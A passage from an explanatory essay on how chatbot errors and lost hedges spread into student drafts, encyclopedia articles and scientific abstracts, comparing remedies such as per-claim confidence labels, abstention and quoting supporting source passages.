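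Errors also made later errors more likely. When 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Facts in an encyclopedia article depend on one another less than these units do, and DNA sequences are a poor proxy for local history. Still, a student who finds several errors near the top of a chatbot's draft has good reason to distrust the rest.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model trained to split its answer into separately checkable claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1, which is the level of detail an editor needs. It can also leave out the doubtful claims. In a paragraph about a bridge, for example, it could name the river and the county but omit an uncertain date.

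### What happens to a hedge when someone rewrites it

Suppose the student gets all 1,000 of Model B's claims with accurate labels, but removes the labels when she pastes the text into an article. A reviewer with time for 200 checks then has to pick claims at random, and he leaves about 80 errors, as he would have with Model A. With the labels, he would have left 16.

Several studies suggest that rewriting removes expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine mostly removed conversational hedges, the same kind as a chatbot's "I'm not sure, but". Formal hedges increased in some versions, but by less than the conversational ones decreased.

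Published science shows a similar change. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" in abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after the spread of language models. Their frequency fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with AI editing that removes caution, but the counts don't track how any particular sentence was edited, and authors may have become more assertive for other reasons. The Cureus paper, which cited the bixonimania preprint without caution, is a single example of the same change.

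*Possible or Definite?* (2026) measures whether models preserve uncertainty when they rewrite clinical notes, either as a summary for another clinician or in plain language for the patient. It first counts how many findings remain, then how many of those keep the same level of uncertainty. "Possible pneumonia" might disappear, stay as it is or become "pneumonia". Researchers could apply the same count to a chatbot's answer, the student's draft and the published article to find the step at which hedges are lost.

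Software might carry the labels further than people do. Wikipedia's visual editor already warns about hidden data in text pasted from major chatbots, and such data could in principle include a confidence for each sentence. The data would be lost if the student retyped the text, and it would not help if the confidences were wrong.

### Truth and support from the source

A claim can be true and still be missing from the source cited for it, as with the farmers' grain and the county history. A remedy for published errors therefore has to deal with bad footnotes as well as doubtful claims.

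Declining to answer is the safest remedy once text starts to circulate, because it leaves no claim for someone to repeat without its uncertainty label. It also discards more useful information than the other remedies, as the 52% figure in Yona and colleagues' simulation shows. And a model that declines only when it is uncertain about a fact will still attach bad citations to true statements.

Labeling each claim with the model's confidence keeps the right answers and shows an editor which claims to check first. This depends on the model being more confident in its right claims than in its wrong ones within the same text, which Amit and colleagues often did not find. The labels must also reach someone with time to act on them, and readers respond to them less than their designers might hope.

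Of these remedies, only quoting the supporting passage directly addresses failed verification. It also makes checking faster. If a reviewer needs five minutes to find the right page of a source, 200 checks take 1,000 minutes. With the passage already beside each claim, a check might take one minute, so the reviewer could check all 1,000 claims in the same time and would not have to rely on the model's confidence to pick out the doubtful ones.

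The software must copy the passage from the document, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as a title. A text search can then confirm that the words are there, but someone still has to judge whether they support the claim. A passage could pass both checks and still be false if its source is false, as with the bixonimania preprint.

Artificial Analysis describes a legal benchmark of 120 tasks that checks everything a model writes against the documents it was given. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This extends the penalty for guessing about facts to guessing about what sources say, but only where the software has the documents. If the county history exists only on paper, the chatbot has no passage to quote, and the student will have to read the book before citing it.
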